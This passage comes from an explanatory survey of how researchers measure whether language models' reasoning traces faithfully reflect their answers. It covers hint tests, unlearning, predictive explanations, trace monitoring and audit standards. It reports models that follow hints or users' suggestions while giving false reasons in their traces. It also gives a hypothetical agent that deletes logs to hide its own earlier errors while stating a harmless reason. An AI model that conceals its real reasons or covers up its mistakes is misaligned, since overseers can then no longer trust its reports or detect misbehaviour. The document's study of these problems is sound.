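An explanation written after the answer can't have caused it, but it may still help a reader predict the model's other answers, because the same network produced both. If a model answers "no" and then mentions the patient's normal cholesterol, a reader may correctly guess that high cholesterol would have changed the answer.

The evidence is mixed on whether traces help readers predict the model better than these later explanations do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, compared the two on yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge. Traces raised the accuracy of a weaker observer, itself a language model, by 30.2 percentage points on average, and later explanations raised it by 31.5. For a stronger observer, the gains were 14.9 and 15.6 points.

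In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), Hong and Roth also tested reading comprehension. They had an observer predict three models' answers to a second question about the same passage. Traces raised the share of exact matches by 18.4 to 24.0 points, while later explanations raised it by only 2.8 to 4.5 points.

One likely reason is that the traces contained more information about the passage. One trace stated that the passage never mentioned an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the second question asked when that office was founded. This information would help an observer predict any competent model's answer. A trace from Llama 3 8B raised prediction accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama itself and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models, whose answers it could not have influenced.

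Mayne and colleagues made a similar comparison. They took the top three models in each family and replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
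| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In every family, the models' own explanations helped more than other models' explanations did, and the differences were statistically clear. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack. But other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit.

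The remaining benefit could still be real, because two models may both rely on cholesterol, and then one model's explanation also describes the other accurately. But the same result would appear if the explanation only taught the observer some medicine. The few extra points from a model's own explanation are the hardest to explain this way, so they are the study's best evidence that explanations contain information about the particular model.

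Prediction can support the claim that an explanation correctly identifies what the model responds to. It doesn't show that the answer depended on the text; the editing tests measure that dependence.

### Traces that help no reader

An answer can also depend on a trace that doesn't help anyone predict the next answer. The program that lists Catalan numbers depends on its list, but a reader who doesn't know the formula would struggle to work out the next number from it.

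Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found realistic cases where traces did little to help readers predict the model's behavior. In one, a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". Qwen3-8B described the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In most of the traces, the model planned the timeline without discussing how to portray him. When the researchers gave the character a fictional name, only 3 of 30 responses made him peace-seeking. The traces may well have shaped the timeline, but nothing in them indicated that the name mattered so much.

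In another case, the trace gave the wrong reason. The model had to choose two shows from a list of 14, and it wrote in its trace that it chose *Phineas and Ferb* because the show was a big hit. It chose the show in all 30 responses when the show was first in the list, but in only 4 when it was last. A reader who believed the trace would have expected the order to make little difference.

To find such cases, the researchers had a language model look for unexpected behaviour in responses to real users' prompts, then edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses when the code's two parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". Observers then had to predict whether a particular edit would change the behaviour.

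The results were much less encouraging than those of Mayne and colleagues. The researchers asked two Qwen models to explain what they had done and gave the explanations to five observers, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The observers predicted the models' behavior no better with the explanations than with the original conversation alone. After the models were trained on explanations from the earlier investigations, their explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones worse. These explanations described specific edits in confident terms and were often wrong.

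Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the type of task explains the difference from the earlier study. Mayne and colleagues asked for yes-or-no judgments about tidy lists of features, so a model could say which features mattered. The newer study used long, untidy conversations and deliberately looked for behaviour that was hard to anticipate. Its results therefore apply mainly to the cases in which people are most likely to want an explanation, and are a poor guide to how useful explanations are on average.

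NSG also depends on the strength of the observer. Strong observers could already predict much from the conversation, so an explanation had less room to help them and a bad one had more room to hurt. Hong and Roth's stronger observer also gained about half as much as the weaker one. Whether an explanation accurately describes a model can't depend on who reads it, so NSG is better treated as evidence about faithfulness than as a measurement of it.

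The two studies' findings on self-knowledge also differ. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict, yes or no, whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Each model improved, but the other model, trained on the same data, predicted its behaviour equally well. This test differs from swapping explanations, so it doesn't refute the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found, but it is a reason to be cautious about it.

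### What people gain from explanations

The observers in all of these results were language models. Hong and Roth also tested 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions with and without its explanations. With the explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The accuracy gain is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. It would be an NSG of about 5%.

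One participant's comments show how an explanation can make a reader's prediction worse. GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. The participant concluded from this that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger, and changed a correct prediction to an incorrect one. The comparison didn't determine how GPT-4 would answer the new question.

Hase and Bansal had also found that students' ratings of explanations didn't indicate which ones helped them predict a classifier's output. They tested five explanation methods on students with some training in computing or statistics, and only two clearly improved the students' predictions, each in a limited setting.

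Language models are not a good substitute for human observers here. On the questions that people answered, Hong and Roth's language-model observer made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected if both had guessed at random. The language-model observer's results are more relevant when another model will read the trace, as in automated monitoring. A hospital that expects clinicians to read the traces would need to run the test with clinicians.

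### Training models to write predictive traces

If predictability is a sign of a good trace, developers could reward it during training. Hase and Potts (2026) do this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, using a second model as the observer. In the main version, they add a cue to the question, as in a hint test. The observer reads the trace written with the cue and predicts the model's answer to the question without the cue. They reward the trace if the prediction is correct.

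The model therefore has to acknowledge the cue only when the cue changed the answer. If a trace fails, the model rewrites it to describe the cue's influence, and training then favours a successful rewrite over the original. Rewriting was about five times faster than generating many traces and rewarding the best.

The researchers score the result by combining two rates:

score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognised)

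If the trace attributed the answer to the cue every time, the score would be zero, because the second share would be zero. Training raised the score by about 35 points. On one dataset, the observer detected 12% of influenced answers before training. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms in fewer than 3% of the uninfluenced cases.

In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a spouse's last donut and suggested it wasn't. Before training, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed and didn't mention the suggestion in its trace. After training, it reasoned in the trace that eating the donut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". Its answer still followed the user's suggestion, but a reader could now tell from the trace how it would have answered without it.

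The observer's accuracy improved much less on ordinary variants, such as the same question about a different object, rising by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, an observer who saw only the answers improved too, which showed that the gain there came from more consistent answers rather than more informative traces.

Training on cues that favour an answer also transferred poorly to cues against one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. The score rose from 34% to 72% on cues for an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one. The models seem to have learned to report a particular kind of influence, which is useful but much narrower than learning to explain their answers.

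The method gives some protection against private codes like the one in the devious heat map. The observer isn't trained to read the traces, so plain statements are the easiest way to earn the reward. But the reward doesn't test whether the answer depends on those statements. In the donut example, the model may have settled on "no" before it wrote that it would defer to the user. The sentence would then accurately report the user's influence, but deleting it might not change the answer.

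## Why the measures disagree

The heart-disease example has produced very different results for trace B, and all of them are correct.

| Test | Result for trace B | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Blank the trace | Probability of "yes" falls by 0.05 | Does the model need this text to reach its answer? |
| Replace it with trace A | Probability of "yes" falls by 0.50 | Would other reasoning have changed the answer? |
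| Look for the senior doctor's note | Not mentioned | Does the trace name something known to have moved the answer? |
| Calculate the mediation fraction | 43% or 71% | How much of the note's effect passes through the trace? |
| Have an observer predict the answers for 20 similar patients | Gain of 0.25 | Does the trace help a reader anticipate the model? |

Someone who ran only the hint test would call trace B unfaithful, while someone who only swapped the traces would say that the answer depends heavily on trace B. Both would be right, because the two tests measure different things. Published comparisons are harder to interpret, since some of the tests may also be noisy or may not measure what researchers think they do.

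### Traces that fail one test and pass another

At least 80% of the traces from the three small models that Zaman and Srivastava studied failed the hint test. The researchers then ran two more tests on traces that had failed. In one, they replaced the trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. The other was an unlearning test.

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, designed the unlearning test because deleting a sentence from a trace doesn't remove the knowledge behind it from the network. It has four steps:

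1. The model writes a trace, and the researchers split it into sentences.
2. They briefly train a copy of the model to make one of those sentences less likely, changing only the parts of the network thought to store facts.
3. They ask the copy the original question and have it answer at once, without a trace.
4. They do the same for every other sentence, starting from a fresh copy each time.

A trace passes if unlearning at least one of its sentences changes the answer. A graded score measures how much unlearning each sentence lowers the probability of the original answer.

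Unlearning could also damage the model in general, so Tutek and colleagues check for side effects. On one set of science questions, unlearning made the target sentences 43% less likely on average for Llama 3 8B. About 98% of the model's answers to other questions from the set stayed the same, and its score on a general exam fell only from 63.9% to 63.8%. Tutek and colleagues still treat the share of traces that pass as a lower bound on faithfulness, because a trace can fail when unlearning misses the relevant knowledge or when the model has another valid route to the answer.

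Many traces that failed the hint test passed the dots test or the unlearning test. For Llama 3.2 3B, up to 60% passed the dots test when black squares marked the hinted option, and for every task and hint, at least half of the usable traces passed the unlearning test. Gemma 3 4B, by contrast, did better on the dots test and worse on the unlearning test. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that no single measure fully captures faithfulness.

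The two pass rates describe different traces. A trace passes the dots test only if the answer changes without it, but the unlearning test applies only to questions that the model answers the same way with and without a trace, so a trace that passes the dots test usually can't be given the unlearning test. The dots test detects reasoning that the model needed to write down, while the unlearning test detects stated knowledge that the model uses even when it writes nothing.

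Each trace also has several chances to pass the unlearning test by accident, one for each sentence. In Tutek and colleagues' experiments, unlearning one sentence changed about 2% to 4% of Llama 3.2 3B's answers to other questions. At that rate, 9% to 18% of traces with five sentences, roughly the average in those experiments, would pass by accident. Answers that follow a hint may be easier to change than these were, but accidental changes probably don't explain a pass rate of 50%.

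### Comparisons with expert labels and internal activity

In *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts labelled more than 1,000 traces as faithful or unfaithful, discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. The paper compares automatic tests with these labels using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged traces that the experts also called unfaithful, and recall is the share of the experts' unfaithful traces that the test flagged. If a test flags 40 traces, 20 of them correctly, and there are 50 unfaithful traces, its precision is 50%, its recall is 40% and its F1 is 44%.

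Tests that edited the trace or reordered the answer options scored between 10.7% and 66.7%. The test that removed steps from the trace did worse than random guessing for 5 of the 16 combinations of model and subject. Language models that only read and judged the traces came closest to the experts in 15 of the 16.

This is only weak evidence against the editing tests. The experts couldn't see the models' internal reasoning, so they looked for signs in the text, such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. A language model reading the same text can find the same signs, which gives it an advantage over a test that looks for something else. A trace with a gap may also be accurate, because the model may have skipped that step in its reasoning. The experts' close agreement after their discussions shows only that they applied the criteria consistently.

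*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several measures with a new one based on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features. The features often correspond to recognisable concepts, and only a few are active at once. The researchers find the features that are active both when the model answers directly and when it answers after a reasoning trace. They then remove these features from the direct run and measure how far the probability of the answer falls.

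The measures were compared on logic questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures put the traces in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

| Earlier measure | Rank correlation with the new measure |
|---|---|
| Editing the trace | About 0.10 |
| Unlearning its steps | 0.25 |
| Comparing the trace with circuits inside the network | 0.30 |

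Wang and colleagues expected low correlations because they think the measures capture different aspects of faithfulness. The measured correlations are also imprecise. Unlearning took about 25 minutes per question, and the reported confidence interval implies that they ran it on only about 100 questions. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true value from about 0.06 to 0.43. The circuit result is also hard to interpret because a higher score on that measure means a less faithful trace. Taken at face value, a positive correlation therefore means that the two measures tended to disagree about which traces were faithful.

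### Three ways to score the same traces

Researchers can also get different results from the same test by scoring it differently. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) classified the 10,276 hint-test cases from *Lie to Me* in three ways.

| Classifier | Traces counted as disclosing the hint |
|---|---|
| A search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
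| The same search, then a vote by three language models on the remaining traces | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The measures differ much more for some hints than they do overall. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the search and vote found disclosure in 97.3% of traces, and Claude found it in 53.9%. The search and vote found disclosure in 883 cases where Claude did not, and the reverse happened in 2 cases.

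The two classifiers agreed on 56.5% of these traces, which is hardly better than chance. If they had handed out their labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on 53.7%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For the professor's opinion, it is (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537), or 0.06, and for hints about the automated grader, it is 0.42. Without this correction for chance agreement, a poor classifier can look good. For example, the judge in Zaman and Srivastava's hint test agreed with their own labels 80% of the time but missed most real disclosures.

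Most of the disagreement about the professor's suggestion came from traces that mention it, announce a careful analysis and "also arrive at B". The pattern search counts this as disclosure. Claude doesn't, because the model presents its agreement with the professor as a coincidence. Young considers both readings defensible. But these cases are in the dataset because the model changed its answer to match the hint, so when it claims to have reached B independently, it is probably giving a false account. Claude's reading is better for someone who wants to know why the model answered as it did, while the pattern search may be enough for a monitor that only has to detect the hint. Claude can also be too generous. It counted a reference to the "expected format" as disclosure of a metadata hint.

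The choice of classifier also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 under the search and vote, with 98.9%, but seventh under Claude, with 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. Young had no human labels for these traces, so we can't tell which ranking is closer to the truth.

### Which traces count

Researchers also differ in which cases they include. Hint tests keep the cases where the hint changed the answer, and the unlearning test keeps those where the answer is the same with and without a trace. Other analyses keep only correct answers. Pan and Pan reviewed 18 papers and found that the rule for including cases sometimes changed between analyses in the same paper.

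Keeping only correct answers tends to raise the score, partly because it favours easy problems, and models also respond better to edits on those. To measure how models respond to edits, Pan and Pan gave them arithmetic problems, changed one intermediate value in each, and checked whether the model reached the new correct answer.

| Model | Number of problems | Score on all problems | Score on those first answered correctly |
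|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 55.5% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 52.7% | 58.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 50.7% | 58.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 44.0% | 45.6% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the highest score on all problems but only the third highest on the correct ones, where the top three scores are too close to rank with confidence. The increase was statistically clear for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Differences in how many steps the problems needed accounted for 43% of GLM-5.3's increase, and the rest is unexplained. Because these edits changed the problem and not the trace, the bias could be larger or smaller in tests that edit traces.

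### Different properties, noise or invalid tests

Scores agree much better when they come from the same edit. In Resck and colleagues' work, any two of their three scores had a correlation of at least 0.67 for each kind of edit, and the two graded scores ranked the answers almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 1.00. The choice of edit made more difference than the choice of score. Their finding about knowledge questions in languages with little training text held under three kinds of edit, but cutting the trace short produced no clear trend.

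The three scores can agree and still be noisy, because they all come from the answer probabilities before and after the same edit. If that edit happened to produce an odd result, it would affect all three.

Noise can make two measures of the same property look unrelated. If a measure's reliability is the share of its variation that would recur in a repeat of the test, then, with independent errors:

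observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Two measures of the same property, each with a reliability of 0.5, would have an observed correlation of 0.5. For the correlation to be as low as 0.10, both reliabilities would have to be about 0.1, meaning that nine-tenths of the variation in each measure was noise. Some tests may be that noisy, but noise is probably only part of the reason for the lowest correlations.

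The disagreements also follow patterns that random errors wouldn't produce, such as the 883 to 2 split. In Zaman and Srivastava's tests of two larger models, up to 72% of the traces that had failed the hint test passed the dots test when black squares marked the hinted option. When the question's metadata stated the answer, almost none did, except for one model on one set of questions. This fits the mediation results, in which the metadata hint's direct effect was usually larger than its indirect effect. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to arise because the tests measure different properties.

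Some tests may still be invalid. Comparing tests with one another can't settle this, since two might agree only because they share a flaw.

### Testing the tests

To check a measure directly, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates such explanations by changing the facts a model works from.

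The researchers make two versions of a model, one that treats Rihanna as a researcher and one that treats her as a lawyer, and ask both whether she is a singer. Both should answer "no", but for different reasons, so an explanation that says she is a researcher is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. In another task, the model has to count the fruits among "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit". The usual answer is two. A version that classes countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture should also answer two, but it would count the countertop instead of the grape.

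The researchers then take one version of the model and have the measure score both explanations. The measure succeeds if it gives the faithful one a higher score:

diagnosticity = pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher / all pairs

Researchers tested seven measures, including simulatability and four kinds of trace edit, on two models and four tasks. All seven often did no better than a random baseline.

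Graded scores did better than yes-or-no scores, but part of that advantage may come from the formula, which counts a tie as a failure. A graded measure that scored explanations at random would almost never produce a tie, so it would succeed on half of the pairs. A yes-or-no measure that decided by coin toss would tie on half of the pairs and succeed on only a quarter.

Given enough pairs, the benchmark can detect a valid measure even if it is noisy, because such a measure would still favour the faithful explanation slightly more than half the time. With 1,000 pairs, a success rate of 55% would be about three standard errors above one half. A graded measure whose success rate stays near one half over that many pairs contains almost no information about which explanation is faithful.

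The benchmark is less good at separating an invalid measure from one that captures a different property. The main experiments changed the facts by putting new ones in the prompt. If the prompt says that Rihanna is a researcher, the model can answer "no" without any explanation, so replacing either explanation with dots should not change the answer. The dots test would correctly show that the answer depends on neither explanation, but the benchmark would count that as a failure. A test that scores poorly doesn't show whether an explanation gives the right reason, but it might still measure causal dependence accurately.

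The known answers aren't completely certain either. Zaman and Srivastava wrote the explanations to fit the changed facts instead of having the models write them, and models may react differently to text they would not have produced. A model may also keep using the old fact after the change, which would make the label wrong.

Even with these limits, the result casts doubt on treating a high score as proof that a trace gives the model's real reasons. The measures often couldn't pick out the real reason even when the alternative was plainly false of the model.

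### What makes a score comparable

A reader can compare two papers' scores only if both report how they produced them. The essentials are:

- what the researchers changed, what they put in its place, and whether any hint stayed in the prompt;
- the formula, including how a mediation fraction treats interactions;
- which cases they counted, how many they dropped, and what they did with unreadable answers;
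- who or what judged the traces, with the full instructions for a language-model judge and its agreement with human labels;
- the exact model version, the task, the sampling settings and the number of traces per question;
- the score that a trivial strategy would get, such as random guessing or mentioning everything in the prompt.

Small choices on this list can change the results. Pan and Pan counted missing and unreadable answers as failures in their main analysis, and the gap shrank for all four models when they left those answers out. They recommend scoring every trace where possible, and otherwise stating how traces were chosen for inclusion.

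Young recommends using at least two classifiers and reporting the range, for example "69.7%–82.6% depending on classifier stringency". This is cheap, since the Claude judgments for all 10,276 traces cost $48.99. A range is most useful when the classifiers detect the same thing. If one detects any mention of the hint and another detects an admission that the hint mattered, a paper should report the two figures separately and explain what each one measures.

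A comparable result for trace B would be that replacing it with trace A, while keeping the note in the prompt, lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.90 to 0.40 for this patient. Another researcher could repeat that test, but not one reported only as "trace B is 50% faithful", because that report omits what was changed and what was measured.

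## How much dependence an audit needs

An auditor usually has a specific question and rarely needs to know how faithful a trace is in general. To answer that question, someone reviewing a hospital's diagnostic model may need the model's diagnosis to depend on the trace a lot, a little or not at all.

| What the auditor wants to know | What the trace must be like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Did a forbidden factor affect the answer? | Complete, if the auditor has only the trace | Change the factor and compare the answers |
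| Did the model use the derivation it wrote? | The answer depends on the steps, and they describe the process correctly | Swap in other sound reasoning and look for hidden routes |
| Is there any sign of harmful intent? | Some of the relevant reasoning is visible | Measure how often a reader catches known cases |

Suppose the hospital forbids its model from relying on colleagues' opinions. The senior doctor's note turned a probable "no" into a probable "yes", so the model breaks the rule whatever trace B contains. The auditor can find this out without the trace, but needs to check individual cases as well as the average. A patient's sex might raise the probability of a "yes" by 0.20 for half the patients and lower it by 0.20 for the rest, so that the average effect is zero.

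A trace is more useful when the auditor doesn't know which factor to test, because any factor it mentions is a lead. It matters most when the auditor can't rerun the model, for instance because the supplier has retired it. The trace must then mention every factor that influenced the answer, and the auditor can't confirm this from old records alone.

An audit of how the model derived its answer needs more dependence. Suppose a benefits office must calculate each award with a published formula. A model that recalls the right amount from similar cases breaks this rule, even if its written working is flawless. The office could have an ordinary program calculate the award from the figures in the trace, so that the award has to follow from them, but something the trace omits could still have influenced those figures.

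### What a monitor needs

A monitor reads traces to look for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues argue that a trace can be valuable for this even if it doesn't represent all of the model's reasoning. They suggest that a model might reveal a harmful plan either because it needs to write the plan down to carry it out or because it tends to write such things down.

A clean trace, meaning one in which the monitor finds nothing, is stronger evidence of safety when the model depends more on its written reasoning. Suppose that 1% of runs involve a harmful plan and that the monitor never raises a false alarm. If the model has to write down nearly all its reasoning, so that 99% of harmful plans are visible in the trace, a clean trace lowers the probability of a harmful plan from 1% to about 0.01%. If only 30% are visible, a clean trace lowers it only to 0.7%. Korbak and colleagues warn that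 when a task doesn't require written reasoning, monitoring can catch some misbehaviour but isn't strong evidence of safety by itself. Since models tend to depend more on written reasoning when tasks are harder, a clean trace is most reassuring for harmful acts that take a lot of planning.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, tested how much a monitor can learn from incomplete traces. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), it gave models maths problems that they had failed in all ten earlier attempts, along with a clue to the answer. If a model then answered correctly, it had almost certainly used the clue. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer outright, and others required several steps to work out.

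METR distinguishes two standards of faithfulness. The strict one requires the trace to acknowledge the clue. The relaxed one also accepts a trace that contains every major step in working out the clue. In one example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, later brings up the sum of 16 and 7, and answers 23. This trace fails the strict standard because it gives a false source for the numbers, but it passes the relaxed one because it includes the calculation.

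Models often failed the strict standard, even on complex clues. But among 21,272 runs in which they couldn't have used the clue without writing something down, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. A separate model read each trace without seeing the clue and judged whether the answer came from a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and 96.2% of those that didn't. It identified about 99% of the runs that used a clue even when the clue was simple enough to need no working.

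These results probably overstate how well monitoring would work in practice. METR had to push the models hard to use the clues, which left unusual text in the traces and probably made detection easier. The runs with and without clues also used different problems and prompts. METR expects simple influences to be much harder to see, such as a model taking a protected characteristic into account when it reviews a CV. The senior doctor's note is a similarly simple influence.

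Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when harmful runs are rare. If 10 of 10,000 runs are harmful, a monitor with METR's detection rates would flag nearly all 10, along with about 380 harmless ones, so only about 2.5% of its flags would be correct. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a quick second look, but not if auditors treat each flag as proof of wrongdoing. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful when generating a new response takes few resources.

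*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) suggests two measures of how easy a model is to monitor. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the trace, and coverage is whether the trace contains the reasoning a reader would need to reach the same output. Both take little work to measure, since a language model can score them by reading the trace. But trace B would probably score well on both, because it is clear and its discussion of the ST segment and the chest pain is enough to lead a reader to "yes".

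A trace can let a reader predict what a model will do even if it omits the main reason. Suppose an AI agent writes that it will delete some log files to free up disk space, but it is deleting them mainly because they contain evidence of an earlier error. A monitor that blocks all log deletions works whatever the reason. An investigator who relies on the trace to learn whether the agent conceals its errors would draw the wrong conclusion. A trace that predicts the action is therefore enough when the action itself is forbidden, but not when the reason determines whether the action is acceptable.

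### Cut-offs for traces

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) proposes an explicit rule for when a trace fails. A second model rewrites one step so that it contradicts the original, and the first model continues from there. The faithfulness score is 1 − *S*, where *S* is the similarity between the original answer and the new one on a scale from 0 to 1. The trace fails if *S* and the strength of the edit are both above their respective cut-offs.

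The second condition is sensible, since a trivial change of wording shouldn't alter the answer. But the paper gives no value for either cut-off and no reason for choosing one. The choice could greatly change how many traces fail. If five edits gave similarities of 0.97, 0.93, 0.88, 0.70 and 0.30, a cut-off of 0.95 would fail one trace, 0.90 would fail two and 0.85 would fail three.

| Type of question | Average faithfulness score | Traces that failed |
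|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Maths and logic | 0.329 | 20% |

The amount of data behind these figures is unclear. Khanzadeh describes 500 queries but reports an overall failure rate of 76.7% from an audit of 30 traces. The percentages in the table can't all come from those 30 traces, because a failure rate that rounds to 96% requires at least 23 traces and one that rounds to 92% requires at least 12 more. If the overall figure comes from 30 traces, the true rate could plausibly be between about 59% and 88%.

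The rule also penalises good corrections. In one case, the edited first step denied that humans cause climate change, and the model still gave nearly the same answer as before. Khanzadeh observes that the model often corrected such contradictions in later steps, so failing the rule doesn't show that the model's normal reasoning has no effect on its answers.

Other cut-offs have a clearer rationale. METR classed a clue as requiring written work if the model had at most a 1% chance of solving it without any, and as trivial if the chance was at least 99%. This separates the clear cases from the uncertain ones in between, though METR calls the measure a very rough proxy. Mohammad and colleagues based their detector's cut-off on a permitted error rate. Someone still has to decide how many errors to permit, but a hospital can discuss that more easily than a similarity score.

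Barez and colleagues insist on verification but leave open "which guarantees to meet". They say the need for evidence depends partly on how much someone claims for the trace, and the categories in their survey of 1,000 papers could be used to grade such claims. They separated papers that mention interpretability only in passing from those that present traces to people as explanations (15.2%), those whose methods rely on traces (18.6%) and those that rely on traces for safety or deployment (3.1%). It would be reasonable to require stronger evidence at each successive level.

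### Low risk on weak evidence

Reviewers of AI companies' safety claims also lack an agreed standard. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature because companies seldom make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does make a series of claims about misalignment, meaning models with aims their developer didn't intend. Many of them use verbal grades, such as the claim that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities".

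Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed these claims for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but removed nothing.

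The review covered Anthropic's whole argument, and traces could be only part of that. Still, it shows that an auditor can accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the evidence for it. Weak evidence from a model's traces may be tolerable if the model can't do much harm. The same evidence may be inadequate for a more capable replacement, even if its traces are just as faithful.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Both can be true because an early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high. A hospital could likewise set two limits on the share of misleading traces, perhaps investigating at 2% and suspending the model at 5%.

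### The search for surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have tried to set a cut-off for the share of an effect that passes through an intermediate step. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about, as blood pressure does for strokes. Trials that use surrogates can finish sooner, but a drug may improve the surrogate and still harm patients. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. By 1991, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo.

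In 1992, Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin proposed to validate surrogates by the proportion of the treatment effect they explain:

proportion explained = 1 − (effect after adjusting for the surrogate / effect without adjusting)

They proposed accepting a surrogate only if the lower end of the confidence interval for this proportion exceeded a chosen value, such as 0.5 or 0.75. Surrogates do not begin to work at either value.

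This proportion is closely related to the mediation fraction, which was 71% or 43% for the senior doctor's note, depending on whether the trace gets credit for the interaction. Trace B would therefore pass a 50% cut-off on one calculation and fail it on the other, even though both use the same data.

Lin, Fleming and De Gruttola criticised the measure in 1997. Its estimates are usually too imprecise to be useful unless the treatment effect is very large compared with its standard error, and, like the mediation fraction, the "proportion" can fall below 0 or exceed 1. Statisticians later used evidence from many trials to estimate how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the real outcome. IQWiG, Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments, has used a demanding cut-off, treating a surrogate as valid if the lower confidence limit of the correlation between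 the two effects is at least 0.85.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes surrogates that researchers have validated from those that are only reasonably likely to predict a benefit, rather than applying one number to all of them. The second kind can support accelerated approval, for which the manufacturer generally has to confirm the benefit in a later trial. The FDA's public table lists each surrogate with a disease, a patient population and a type of drug, so acceptance for one use doesn't carry over to others.

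Auditors of traces could borrow the many-trials approach by testing many kinds of hint instead of trusting a high share measured with one kind. But a surrogate only has to carry the effect, while an explanation also has to inform its reader. Trace B could carry all of the note's effect and still not inform the patient.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The law on credit decisions is closer to what the patient needs. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles people who are refused credit to a statement of the specific principal reasons. A lender can't just tell them they failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that the lender may not leave out a principal one.

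The commentary, however, lets lenders leave a good deal out. It suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and it doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. This is a practical compromise in the dispute over whether an omission makes a trace unfaithful, because it allows minor factors to go unmentioned but not major ones.

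The regulation doesn't specify how large an influence has to be to count as a principal reason. For credit scores, the commentary describes acceptable ways to rank reasons. A lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just qualified, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Ranking needs no absolute cut-off, but the lender still has to decide how many reasons to list.

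Suppose a lender's tests show that an applicant's debts lowered the probability of approval by 0.40, a short job history by 0.25, their postcode by 0.20 and their type of phone by 0.01. A trace that mentions only the debts and the job history can leave out the phone. Leaving out the postcode is much harder to defend, since it mattered almost as much as the job history. Trace B would clearly fail a standard like this.

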